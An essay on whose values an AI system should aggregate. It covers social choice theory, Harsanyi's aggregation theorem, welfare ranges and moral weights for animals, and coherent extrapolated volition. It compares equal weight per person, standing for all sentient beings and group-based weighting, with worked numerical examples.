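# Whose Values Should an AI System Aggregate? Equal Weight, Weight by Consciousness and Weight by Group

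## What aggregation is and where the weights enter

Aggregation means combining the wishes or the welfare of many individuals into a single ranking of options. Elections do this by counting votes, and markets through what people buy and sell. The formal study of such procedures, social choice theory, goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's work on voting in 1785, and its modern form owes most to a 1951 book by the economist Kenneth Arrow. An AI system that serves one person can try to learn what that person wants, but a system that affects thousands of people, and perhaps animals, also needs a rule for who counts and how much.

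In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what they are. Watching people reduces that uncertainty, but it does not establish how large a gain to one person makes up for a loss to another. Russell lists decisions that affect several people's interests among the open problems of his approach.

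An individual has *standing* if its values or welfare enter the calculation. An individual's *weight* is the number by which the system multiplies that individual's welfare or preference before combining it with everyone else's. The main proposals differ on standing, weight or both. Some give equal weight to every living person. Others extend standing to every sentient being, meaning any being that can have experiences that feel good or bad, or scale each being's weight to its consciousness. Others favour a group, such as the system's owners, a nation or the human species.

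An invented case helps to distinguish the proposals. An organisation with 100 members runs an AI system that must choose one of three plans, and the choice affects the members, 900 other people and 10,000 hens. Plan A benefits only the members. Plan B benefits all 1,000 people a little and makes the hens slightly worse off. Plan C benefits only the hens. Even a system that predicts the effects of each plan perfectly cannot choose until someone has decided whose welfare counts and how much.

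### Three choices a designer cannot hand over

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the designer's task into standing (whose values the system includes), measurement (how it finds out what those values are) and aggregation (how it combines them). He argues that a designer cannot stay neutral by having the machine learn its ethics from society, because society has many aggregate views, depending on how one makes these three choices. Somebody has to make them before the process can start, and the designer cannot "let the AI figure it out", because the choices determine how the AI would do so. Baum compares this with voting rights: women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. He is arguing against proposals such as coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that a superintelligence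 should do what living humans would agree on if they knew more and had thought longer, and "bottom-up" ethics, in which a machine picks up values from the people around it, roughly as a child does.

Baum's example of a self-driving car shows how ordinary the problem is. Driving faster saves the occupants time, while driving slower saves energy and suits almost everyone else. He cites a study that found energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how designers program the car, which adds up to a lot of energy across a global fleet. If the car learns its driving style from the people who ride in it, its designers have given standing only to the occupants, whether or not they thought of it that way.

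Suppose they then settle on the owner alone, and she is an environmentalist who happens to drive fast. A record of her driving will suggest that she favours speed, while a questionnaire will probably suggest that she favours saving energy. Both methods are easy to build, and either could arguably reveal her real view. Different methods can produce very different results. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future, in which the measured rates ran from −6%, at which later gains count for more than present ones, to infinity, at which later gains count for nothing.

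Even clear answers can be hard to combine. Suppose one voter ranks three proposals in the order X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. A majority prefers X to Y, a majority prefers Y to Z, and a majority prefers Z to X, so majority voting yields no overall ranking, a problem known as Condorcet's paradox. One natural response is to ask how strongly each voter feels, since a strong preference for Z may outweigh two faint ones against it. But this requires a way to compare strength of feeling between people, and some people hold values that they refuse to trade for anything else. If one person treats heavy pollution as absolutely forbidden and another treats restrictions on driving the same way, a system that takes both at their word has to put infinite weight on both sides.

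Baum also concludes that choosing between a system that learns society's ethics and one that follows a fixed theory matters less than choosing who has standing. That seems right for the question of weights, because a machine programmed to maximise welfare needs a list of the beings whose welfare counts, just as a machine that polls opinions needs a list of respondents.

### What goes into the sum

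"Preferences" and "values" cover several things, and an aggregation rule that suits one can be a poor rule for another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) separates three kinds of preference. Elicited preferences are the answers a training method collects from people. Welfare preferences concern only a person's own life. All-things-considered preferences are judgements of overall goodness, including moral and social considerations. The paper distinguishes all three from preferences over ethical views, which are Baum's subject.

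Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a survey that asks users whether they would personally enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes. If the aim is to serve people's immediate welfare, counting those answers equally is enough. If the aim is to find out what people think is right once they consider the law and the authors, it is the wrong question, and no choice of weights will fix that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto. They raise a similar worry about ratings of harmful content. When most raters are insensitive to some form of discrimination, counting ratings equally can produce a system that harms the people they overlook. This worry applies to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's comparisons of its answers. The method began as a way to learn from one person,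 but developers now almost always pool the comparisons of many labellers. This pooling is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its place in each voter's ranking.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives a longer list of things an AI could align with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, and values. These can differ even for one person. King Midas got what he instructed but not what he intended. An addict's behaviour reveals a preference for something that harms him, and a perfectly informed person can still want to hurt a neighbour. The most troubling case for aggregation, which Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen, is that people who have lived with deprivation often learn to want little. Even if two systems give such people formally equal weight, one that adds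 up preferences will record a small benefit from helping them where one that adds up interests would record a large benefit.

Gabriel also asks whether only human interests matter, and here the choice of what to add up has large consequences. A hen can be in pain, frightened or comfortable, and her life can go better or worse for her. These facts about her welfare are enough to make her a candidate moral patient, a being whose welfare matters for its own sake whether or not it can hold moral views. An ethical view is a judgement about how things ought to go, for others as well as for oneself, and there is no reason to think that a hen has one. She may dislike her cage, but she has no opinion on whether cages are unjust or how a planner should trade her comfort against the price of eggs.

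A system that aggregates welfare can count a hen's welfare directly, but one that aggregates ethical views can include her only through a human proxy who argues for what is good for her. Baum notes that cows and frogs cannot answer questionnaires, and that a designer who relies on their behaviour or brain scans has to make sweeping assumptions about what these mean. At best, such evidence shows what is good or bad for the animal, though Baum describes the task as inferring its ethics.

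An analysis can also count animals' welfare through people's concern for them, but this gives different numbers. *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions* (Dusel and Wieck, 2025) illustrates the difference with a policy that makes lameness less common in farmed pigs. An analyst can enter the improvement as a gain to the pigs, or enter only the benefits to humans, such as lower veterinary bills and the satisfaction of people who care about pigs. In the human-centred version, the pigs have no standing, and their pain counts only as much as people mind it. If the analyst uses both entries, and part of what people report is their concern for the pigs, the pigs' welfare is counted twice, once directly and again through the people who care about them.

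### The weighted sum and Harsanyi's theorem

The simplest way to combine welfare is to multiply each individual's level by a weight and add the results:

W = w₁·u₁ + w₂·u₂ + … + wₙ·uₙ = Σ wᵢ·uᵢ

Here uᵢ is how well individual i fares under an option and wᵢ is that individual's weight. Of Baum's three choices, standing determines which individuals appear in the sum, measurement provides each uᵢ, and aggregation covers the weights and the decision to add. An aggregate-welfare maximiser is a system that computes W for every option open to it and takes the one with the highest total.

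Adding is one rule among several, and bargaining rules, for instance, combine interests differently. The best-known argument for adding comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published his aggregation theorem in 1955. It concerns lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it for a finite population that stays the same whatever the planner does, with three premises:

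- Each individual's ranking of lotteries, from worse to better for that individual, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. It is then possible to assign numbers to outcomes so that the individual ranks lotteries by their probability-weighted average.
- The overall ranking, from worse to better all told, obeys the same axioms.
- The overall ranking respects unanimity (the Pareto condition). If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also strictly better for someone, it is strictly better overall.

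Given these premises, a weighted sum of individual utilities must represent the overall ranking. If each individual has the same expected utility under two lotteries, neither lottery is worse for anyone, so by the Pareto condition they are equally good overall. The overall value of a lottery therefore depends only on the individuals' expected utilities. Now suppose a fair coin decides between two lotteries. Each individual's expected utility for the coin toss lies halfway between their expected utilities for the two lotteries, and because the overall ranking obeys the same axioms, the overall value must lie halfway too. The same reasoning applies to a coin of any bias. A function of individual utilities that behaves this way for every mixture has to be linear, so it multiplies each individual's utility by a weight, sums the results, and adds a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. A planner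 who cares about equality for its own sake, and so wants a gain to count for more when it goes to someone badly off, has to give up one of the premises.

Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes, but later authors repaired it in several ways. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of the Pareto condition still lead to a rule close to a weighted sum. Disagreement about facts is a more serious difficulty. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), which applies the theorem to the design of AI objectives, points out that the theorem assumes one agreed set of probabilities and fails when individuals' probabilities differ. Two groups may both favour a gamble because each is sure of winning, and such unanimity is a weak reason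 for a planner to take the gamble. Where the theorem does hold, the same weights apply in every situation and for every policy.

The theorem does not determine how large the weights are. The strong form of the Pareto condition makes every weight positive, so a being with standing cannot have a weight of zero, but the premises allow a weight of one millionth. An AI system that values its owners a thousand times as much as anyone else can satisfy all three premises.

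This gap comes from the problem of comparing welfare between individuals. The utility numbers derived from an individual's ranking of lotteries have no natural unit. Doubling all of them, or adding ten to each, leaves that ranking unchanged. But doubling one individual's numbers in the sum has the same effect as doubling that individual's weight. Harsanyi could therefore write his result as a sum without weights, because each individual's numbers can always be rescaled to absorb the weight. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) states that the theorem cannot guarantee equal weights unless something outside it gives meaning to the size of the units. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, accepts this limit and holds that he established at most a weighted utilitarianism.

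Greaves defends Harsanyi against an objection by Sen and the economist John Weymark, who asked why a number derived from someone's ranking of gambles should measure well-being. A gain of two units might not be twice as good for the person as a gain of one. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no meaning this exact until decision theory supplied one, and that Harsanyi was entitled to make it exact in this way. This answers the charge that he confused two quantities, but a real system's figures for a hen would come from observations of her condition, not from her attitude to gambles. The theorem supports adding those figures only if we also assume that they track the utilities for which Harsanyi proved it.

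Harsanyi also gave a separate argument for equal weights. A rational observer who had an equal chance of being any member of society, and had to choose before finding out which, would maximise average utility and so weight everyone equally. This is a reason for a planner not to favour friends, but it does not settle who has standing, because someone must first specify whom the observer might turn out to be. The argument gives equal weight to 1,000 people if the observer could be any of them, and to 11,000 people and hens if the observer could be any of those. It also assumes that the observer can compare being one individual with being another, a comparison that the aggregation theorem left open.

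Other papers use more technical methods to determine the weights. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* derives equal weights by adding assumptions about alternatives that are comparable across individuals. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) proposes a method that derives unique weights from individuals' preferences over lotteries alone. An early proposal for AI, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), gives every person's values the same maximum and minimum, as a fair way to settle disagreements. This is easy to implement, but its fairness depends on what the endpoints represent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention one person who would find wearing a mask inconvenient and another who will fall severely ill if the first does not wear one. If the endpoints are the worst and best that each person could ever experience, the illness takes up far more of the scale than the inconvenience does.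 But if they are only the worse and better of the two options at hand, each person's preference spans the whole scale, so the two preferences cancel out.

### What a weight is made of

The hens in the example have a scale of their own, from −1 for the worst a hen can feel to +1 for the best. Humans have one too. A weight then has to convert hen units into human units, and it helps to write it as a product of three factors:

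weight = probability of sentience × welfare range × group multiplier

The probability of sentience is the chance that a being feels anything at all. Its welfare range is the distance between the best and the worst it can experience, relative to a human's. The group multiplier is the extra or reduced importance the designer gives the being because of the group it belongs to.

The concept of a welfare range owes much to the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Its *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* compares welfare to water and individuals to buckets of different sizes. A larger bucket does not matter more in itself, but more water is at stake when it fills or empties. The paper gives an example with purely illustrative numbers. If a chicken's welfare range is 10% of a human's, and human welfare runs from −50 to +50, then chicken welfare runs from −5 to +5. Suppose a hen in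 a conventional cage is on average halfway to the worst she can feel, at −2.5, and a hen in a cage-free aviary is a quarter of the way, at −1.25. Moving a hen from the cage to the aviary raises her welfare by 1.25 units. On the scales of the running example, she gains 0.25 on her own scale, which is multiplied by 0.1 to give 0.025 on a human's.

That calculation does not treat the hen's welfare as less important than a person's. Rethink Priorities assumes unitarianism, the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally no matter whose they are. This is equivalent to a group multiplier of 1 for everyone. Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* allows a further discount for someone who rejects this assumption, but calls the rejection very hard to defend. Dusel and Wieck, who reviewed 73 publications on the subject, also list welfare capacity and ethical weights as separate decisions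 for the analyst.

The factors are worth keeping separate because different kinds of reasons justify them. Suppose two designers each give hens a weight of 0.02. The first thinks hens are quite likely to be sentient, at 0.8, but that their range is only 0.025 of a human's. The second accepts the same probability with a range of 0.25, then multiplies by 0.1 because hens are not human. Evidence about the brains and behaviour of birds could change the first designer's mind, but the second could accept all such evidence and still apply the discount for not being human, so an argument against that discount has to be a moral one.

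The phrase "equal weight" is also ambiguous. In the example, each individual's welfare is measured on its own scale, so giving a hen the same weight as a person treats a hen's worst suffering as equal to a human's worst suffering. A unitarian need not believe that. If hens can feel only a tenth as much as humans, equal concern for equal welfare gives a hen a weight of 0.1. For humans, people usually assume that the probability of sentience and the welfare range are both 1, so any difference in weight between two people comes from the group multiplier.

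### The three plans under three weightings

Plan A gives each of the 100 members +0.8 and does not affect anyone else. Plan B gives each of the 1,000 people +0.2 and each of the 10,000 hens −0.1. Plan C gives each hen +0.5 and does not affect people.

If every person has a weight of 1 and hens have a weight of 0, A totals 100 × 0.8 = 80, B totals 1,000 × 0.2 = 200, and C totals 0. If every being has a weight of 1, B's total drops to 200 − 10,000 × 0.1 = −800, while C's rises to 10,000 × 0.5 = 5,000. If members have a weight of 1, other people 0.1 and hens 0, B totals 38, with 20 from members and 900 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 18 from other people.

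| Weighting | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People 1, hens 0 | 80 | 200 | 0 | B |
| Every being 1 | 80 | −800 | 5,000 | C |
| Members 1, other people 0.1, hens 0 | 80 | 38 | 0 | A |

Each plan wins once, although the facts about who gains and who loses are the same in every row.

The points at which the recommendation switches are easy to find. Keep members at 1, write m for the weight of each other person and h for the weight of each hen. The totals are then:

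A = 80

B = 20 + 180m − 1,000h

C = 5,000h

If all people get equal weight, then m = 1, and plan C beats plan B when 5,000h is greater than 200 − 1,000h, or when h is above 1/30. A designer who thinks that hens would have the full human range if they felt anything, and who gives them no group discount, would rank plan C above plan B at any probability of sentience above 1/30. The median estimate for chickens from Rethink Priorities, 0.332, is about ten times as high, and it already includes the chance that they are not sentient. The threshold is low mainly because there are 10,000 hens. If there were 1,000, it would be 1/3.

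Now set h to 0 and vary m, the weight of outsiders. Members get 60 more units from plan A than from plan B, but B gives outsiders 180 units. Plan A therefore scores higher only when 80 is greater than 20 + 180m, that is, when m is below 1/3. If the system mildly prefers members, weighting outsiders at 0.9 or even 0.5, it still chooses B.

The two weights also interact. If the strongly partial system weights other people at 0.1 and each hen at 0.01, Plan A still wins, with 80 against 28 for B and 50 for C. If each hen's weight rises to 0.02, C wins with 100, so a system built to favour its members spends its effort on the hens.

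## Equal weight for every living person

Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open, so giving everyone the same weight requires a separate argument. The oldest version is a dictum that John Stuart Mill credited to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism: "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". A headache of a given severity is as bad for a stranger as for a shareholder, so a planner who gives the stranger's headache less weight needs a reason other than how bad it is. Bentham's dictum sets the group multiplier, one of the three factors that make up a weight, to 1 for every human.

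Another argument rests on the all-affected principle from democratic theory, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Baum treats this as one of the main reasons for building AI on society's views, and compares it to the slogan "no taxation without representation". Under this principle, only a building's occupants get a say in a system that runs its heating, since it affects hardly anyone else, but everyone alive gets a say in a superintelligence that reshapes the world.

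Yudkowsky (2004) adds in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that programmers are "ordinary shmucks" with no prior claim to a larger vote than anyone else. He imagines a man called Dennis who says that fairness requires him to own the world. Suppose a programmer asks other people how to handle such requests and deletes each adviser's own name from the advice. None of them can then ask for the world for themselves, so the best policy they can recommend is to ignore all such requests. Yudkowsky also imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are honestly afraid of ruining the future. They would not want an atheist American programmer to rely on his own present views, and since they could not persuade him to consult only Muslims, they would advise him to consult the whole world. Yudkowsky thinks he should follow the advice that he and they would give each other.

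Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and nobody set how much weight each user should get. Those who wrote most often therefore had the most influence, and a vocal minority taught it obscenities. Baum suggests that one vote per person might have worked better.

### How CEV works

Coherent extrapolated volition is the best-known proposal that starts by counting every living person once. It relies on a distinction between what people decide and what they want. Suppose Fred wants a diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is for box A, while his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. A CEV system would model each person's mind and predict how that person's wishes would change under four conditions:

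1. They know more. Fred learns where the diamond is and asks for box B.
2. They think faster, or for longer. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks finds a simpler way after another week's thought.
3. They are more like the people they wish they were. Fred wants to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified at the idea, so the system leaves the killing out of his volition.
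4. They have grown up further together. The system predicts how people would influence one another, not what each would conclude alone in a padded cell.

The system then compares these predicted wishes and acts where they cohere. Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many people's volitions, without strong disagreement from others. The volitions also have to be consistent and reasonably predictable. Agreement does not have to be unanimous or cover everything. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account that Yudkowsky edited with others, gives two examples. The system should stop a rogue AI from turning people into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want that, but it should leave pizza toppings alone, because people would go on wanting different ones. If a system found no agreement even about the paperclips, its designers would probably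 have defined volition badly.

CEV takes into account how strongly people want something as well as how many want it, so the majority does not always win. Yudkowsky writes that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%. If a system added up strengths, the minority would win whenever its members cared, on average, more than six times as much as members of the majority. He gives no such formula, and no unit for comparing the strength of different people's preferences. He does say that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that may be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill everyone's life with them.

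Arbital uses a "parliamentary" model to explain how a minority with strong views can have power. Each participant has limited influence and may use much of it on one issue. In a world with superintelligence, most people would probably gain little from hurting animals, so a small group that strongly objected, such as vegans, could decide the issue without seizing control of a CEV system. Animals would then depend on human sympathy. Whether they should have standing of their own is a separate dispute.

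Two days after first writing the essay, Yudkowsky removed the rules about coherence and influence from the required starting design. He now thought that CEV's first task was to determine what procedure people would want in its place, and that a built-in requirement to compromise might make a better procedure too hard to reach. Under this version, everyone has the same standing at the start, but a large enough majority can rewrite the rules, including the rule about who has standing.

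Baum doubts that idealising people's views improves them. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum assumes that Benatar did not want this before he thought it through. Baum also doubts that letting the predicted people deliberate together would help, since real groups suffer from groupthink and favour their own members. When everyone is counted, one philosopher's odd conclusion has little effect unless many others would come to share it, but there is still no protection against an error that most people would make if they thought for longer.

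### A boundary people can agree on

Yudkowsky's motives for CEV include defending humans and what is best in human nature, leaving room for moral growth, keeping programmers from hijacking humanity's future, keeping humanity in charge of that future, and helping people. He also wants to avoid giving anyone a reason to fight over the system's initial design, and this motive best explains why CEV consults only living humans.

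Arbital illustrates the idea with two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. One says 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other says 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Neither would program an AI with the other's figure, and both would reject a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹. But they could agree to have the AI work out the mass from evidence. People who disagree about morality might likewise agree on a procedure before anyone knows what it will recommend.

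People have to agree on whose values the AI aggregates. Suppose Alice wants the AI to follow her own extrapolated volition and Bob wants it to follow his. To win over Carol, Dennis and Evelyn, Alice would have to persuade them that her volition is closer to theirs than Bob's is. All five can more easily agree on a procedure that consults everyone. Arbital therefore calls "everyone now alive" a Schelling point, an option people settle on because it stands out, even if they cannot negotiate.

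Arbital's explanation of why CEV does not consult other mammals shows that the argument is partly about power. One reason is that humans can decide to consult them later, if that turns out to be right. But Arbital concedes that the system's builders could use the same reasoning to consult only themselves, since they too could decide later to include the rest of humanity. The difference is that other people can support, allow or fight the project, and nonhuman mammals can do none of these.

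The dead cannot fight it either. Some of them contributed to the field, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, and their values are probably closer to ours than an animal's. Arbital answers that the living can choose to consult the dead, and that the dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, cannot object if they don't. Another reason for caution is that the dead outnumber the living by more than ten to one, so if every human who ever lived had an equal vote, the living would hold less than a tenth of the total.

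CEV includes very young children, uncontacted tribes and people in cryonic storage, although they have no power to object. Arbital gives four reasons: ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring powerless dead ones, they will live in the future that the system shapes, their relatives might take offence, and exceptions would complicate the boundary. The first two are good moral reasons, so the ability to start a fight is not the only ground for including someone. The second applies just as well to a child who will be born next year.

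Baum notes that about a quarter of humanity is under 15 and that leaving them out could bias the result, for example because younger people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people. Elections exclude children because they lack mature judgement, but CEV could count the judgement it predicts they would develop. Infants are a harder case because, as Yudkowsky points out, a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult; that idea comes from its parents and its genes. A system that extrapolated only the infant's own wishes might produce a strange kind of super-infant. He would rather let the volitions of humanity as a whole influence how children develop, which means that an infant would count as one person but adults would supply most of the wishes counted on its behalf.

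### Three meanings of "equal"

Counting every person once can mean giving people equal votes, giving equal weight to each unit of their welfare, or giving them influence in proportion to what they have at stake. A small change to the running example shows how far these can differ. This version leaves out the hens. Plan A treats the organisation's 100 members for a painful illness, which is worth +0.8 to each of them. A cheaper version of plan B makes a building slightly cooler, which is worth +0.05 to each of the 1,000 people.

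With equal votes, the outsiders' choice, plan B, wins by 900 to 100. With equal weight per unit of welfare, plan A wins by 80 to 50. The vote would stay at 900 to 100 however small plan B's benefit became, as long as the outsiders still preferred it. Plan A has the higher welfare total whenever that benefit is below 0.08 per person.

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. A member loses 0.75 if plan B wins, and an outsider loses 0.05 if plan A wins, so each member would have 15 times an outsider's voting power. Plan A then wins by 75 to 45, and the margin of 30 equals the difference between the two plans' welfare totals. With two options, these margins always match if everyone votes for what is best for themselves, because the sum of the individual differences in welfare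 equals the difference between the totals.

People do not always vote for the plan that benefits them most. An outsider may vote for plan A because he thinks the sick should come first. Proportional voting counts this opinion but gives it little weight because he has little at stake. The welfare total counts only how much he would have enjoyed a cooler building.

The all-affected principle, that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, does not settle which of these rules to use. Robert Goodin argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the principle is circular, because who is affected depends on which options are up for decision and which one wins, so nobody knows who may decide until after the decision. He would therefore include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which in practice means nearly everyone. This is a strong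 argument for a wide franchise in the case of a superintelligence, but it leaves open whether someone with a great deal to lose should have more influence than someone with very little.

Equal votes have the practical advantage that anyone can check the count. Proportional influence requires someone to measure stakes, and whoever measures them gains power over the result. CEV falls between the two. It gives everyone the same initial standing but counts strong wishes more than weak ones, so its designers still need a way to compare the strength of people's wishes.

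### Rescaling everyone's preferences

A designer who wants to count strength of preference, but has no way to compare it between people, may give everyone's preferences the same range, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* proposes. If each person's worst option on the table scores 0 and the best scores 1, the example of the illness and the cooler building comes out as follows:

| | Plan A (treatment) | Plan B (cooler building) |
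|---|---|---|
| One member, welfare | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| One member, rescaled | 1 | 0 |
| One outsider, welfare | 0 | 0.05 |
| One outsider, rescaled | 0 | 1 |
| All 1,000 people, welfare | 80 | 50 |
| All 1,000 people, rescaled | 100 | 900 |

After rescaling, one person's relief from a painful illness counts exactly as much as another's slightly cooler room. Rescaling multiplies the outsider's preference by 20 and the member's by only 1.33. With two options, the result is again the same as a headcount, although the method appeared to take the strength of preferences into account. Giving everyone's scores the same variance instead of the same range would not help, because with two options it also makes every person's preference the same size.

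Adding a third option can change the result even if nobody wants it. Suppose plan D would leave members at 0 and outsiders at −0.95. Everyone ranks it last. An outsider's scale now runs from −0.95 to 0.05, so plan A scores 0.95 for her and plan B scores 1. For a member, plan A scores 1 and plan B about 0.06. The totals are 955 for plan A and about 906 for plan B, so plan A, the treatment, now wins.

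Fixing the endpoints at the worst and best that a person could ever experience avoids this problem. It relies on the usual assumption that every human has the same welfare range, which is hard to verify but much easier to accept than the claim that illness and mild discomfort matter equally. Rescaling to the options at hand, however, limits what people can gain by exaggerating, which matters for a system that relies on what people report. It would matter less for a system that could model their minds as closely as CEV requires.

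### Whether the powerful would accept it

In an unsigned comment below the Arbital page, a commenter disputes that "everyone now alive" is the obvious boundary. The commenter gives Alice and her friends new positions. Alice wants equal weight for every living person. Bob wants it for every creature whose wishes the system can plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants to weight people by their current influence. Dennis wants equal weight for all humans who have ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants to count the people of future generations. The commenter does not think any of these is a strong Schelling point. Yudkowsky's test of deleting each adviser's name does not settle the choice either, because it excludes "give the world to Dennis" but not Carol's rule, which names nobody.

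The commenter then uses the argument from cooperation against equal weight. If the aim is to avoid conflict, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to defect. Equal weight does nearly the opposite, because it greatly reduces the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, the people best able to build a rival system or block an agreement. Someone who became dictator of the world tomorrow and wanted to be fair could divide all resources equally or leave them where they are, and people would have reasonable objections to both.

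A participant in the discussion of *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* replies that people's self-interested wishes mostly concern how their own lives go, and that the universe has enough resources to let different people live very different lives. The commenter on Arbital had anticipated this reply and accepts it for people who only want happy, normal lives. But many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world. These wishes compete for resources however plentiful resources are, and they may be the ones that matter most to an altruist.

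Whether it makes sense to gamble for more than an equal share of control depends on what a person wants. With about 8 billion people alive, an equal share is one part in 8 billion. If the head of an AI company believed he had a one-in-a-million chance of winning total control, trying would increase his expected share about 8,000 times. That increase may be worth a great deal to him if he wants to fill the galaxy with his idea of a good society, but if a comfortable life is nearly all he wants, it is worth almost nothing and he would be foolish to risk a catastrophe for it. An equal share would still give him more than one part in 8 billion of what he wants, since other people's volitions will partly agree with his.

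The same dispute came up in the comments on *Moral Alignment*, an essay in favour of aligning AI with the interests of all sentient beings. One participant expected real bargaining to leave AI company employees and heads of state "drastically overrepresented", and knew of no bargaining problem that people had solved by weighing everyone in the world equally. Another replied that almost any reasonable division is so much better than a fight over world domination that the details are not worth arguing over. This participant also favoured simple principles, because they are easier to agree on and make an AI's instructions easier to audit. Avoiding a fight is a good reason for everyone to accept a settlement, but it could lead them to accept an unequal one. Equal weight seems easier to defend as a fair demand on powerful people than as a prediction of what they will agree to.

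### Future generations

The argument that people should have a say in what affects them also applies to people not yet born. Baum points out that Earth should remain habitable for a few billion years, so future people could vastly outnumber present ones. He quotes the economist Stephen Marglin, who in 1963 thought it axiomatic that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. An AI built on that axiom might let the present generation use up resources that its descendants will need. Parents may protect the interests of living children, but studies typically find that people give future generations less weight than the present one.

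Defenders of CEV can answer that it consults what people would want after much more thought. Yudkowsky values the trillions or more people who may live later, and he wants the system to look ahead for choices that humanity would come to regret. If most people would come to value future people as he does, future generations will do well without votes. But the evidence that Baum cites comes from actual people, and this is a prediction about idealised ones.

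Giving future people votes creates problems of its own. A powerful system's choices help to determine who will be born, so a system that counted future people's votes could choose its own electorate. Future people would also far outnumber the living. If there were 100 of them for each living person, the living would hold less than 1% of the votes. And because nobody can ask future people what they want, proxies would have to vote for them. Baum warns that different ways of choosing and consulting proxies could produce massively different results. With 100 future people for each living one, proxies would control 99% of the vote, and giving each person an equal vote would do little to limit their power.

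These problems concern votes, but a system can count people's welfare without giving them votes. Waste that leaks in 200 years will make people ill whether or not anyone can consult them now. There is a reasonable case for leaving future people out of the electorate, but it gives a planner no reason to ignore their illness.

### People with malicious values

Equal weight also applies to people who want to hurt others. Baum asks whether a system should learn from mass murderers and serial killers, and notes that some democracies take the vote away from convicted felons. A designer who wants to exclude such people has to define who they are. Ideas about madness have changed greatly over the centuries, and today's may be wrong. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, treat the existence of sociopaths and sadists as a reason to doubt that AI should align with human preferences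 at all.

Extrapolation is supposed to remove some of these wishes, as it removed Fred's wish to kill Steve. That worked because Fred already believed that hatred does not justify killing, but someone without such a belief may stay cruel however long he thinks. Yudkowsky replies to those who expect the worst of humanity that their standard for judging people bad also came from a human mind, so a system that extrapolates human minds has a chance of finding it. He admits that this could fail, and describes what he calls "a real possibility" in which only 20% of people turn out to care about being good. The other 80% might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious minds and torture them, or they might vote to strip the 20% of their standing.

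He still refuses to write a bill of rights into the system, because if he listed ten rights he would expect to get at least three wrong. He would let the programmers decline to run the system, or appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, but he would not let them edit the result. Arbital later adds a check by the project's contributors.

Excluding anyone also makes it harder for people to agree on what the AI should do, as one participant points out in the discussion of *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. Another option is to include everyone but exclude certain preferences. Harsanyi excluded those that come from sadism, envy or malice, though a designer who follows him has to judge which preferences those are.

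The rule that lets a minority with strong preferences prevail also makes malice more dangerous. If one person in a group of 100 would gain 50 units from cruelty and 40 others would each lose 1 unit from minding it, a sum over only these 100 people favours the cruelty by 50 to 40. Some bargaining rules would give the cruel person even more power. If the victims' suffering is also counted, it would usually be large enough to reverse the result. In Yudkowsky's example, however, the victims are newly created minds, and a system that consults only humans now alive would count their pain only to the extent that those humans cared about it.

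## Including every sentient being

The main alternative to consulting only living humans is to give standing to every sentient being. Advocates of this view usually start from a principle of equality that predates the debate about AI.

### Equal consideration of interests

In *All Animals Are Equal*, the first chapter of *Animal Liberation*, Peter Singer adopts Bentham's formula that each counts for one and concludes that our concern for others should not vary with their nature or abilities. His *Practical Ethics* (1993), quoted in Wikipedia's *Equal consideration of interests*, gives the principle its usual wording, that in moral decisions we should give equal weight to "the like interests of all those affected".

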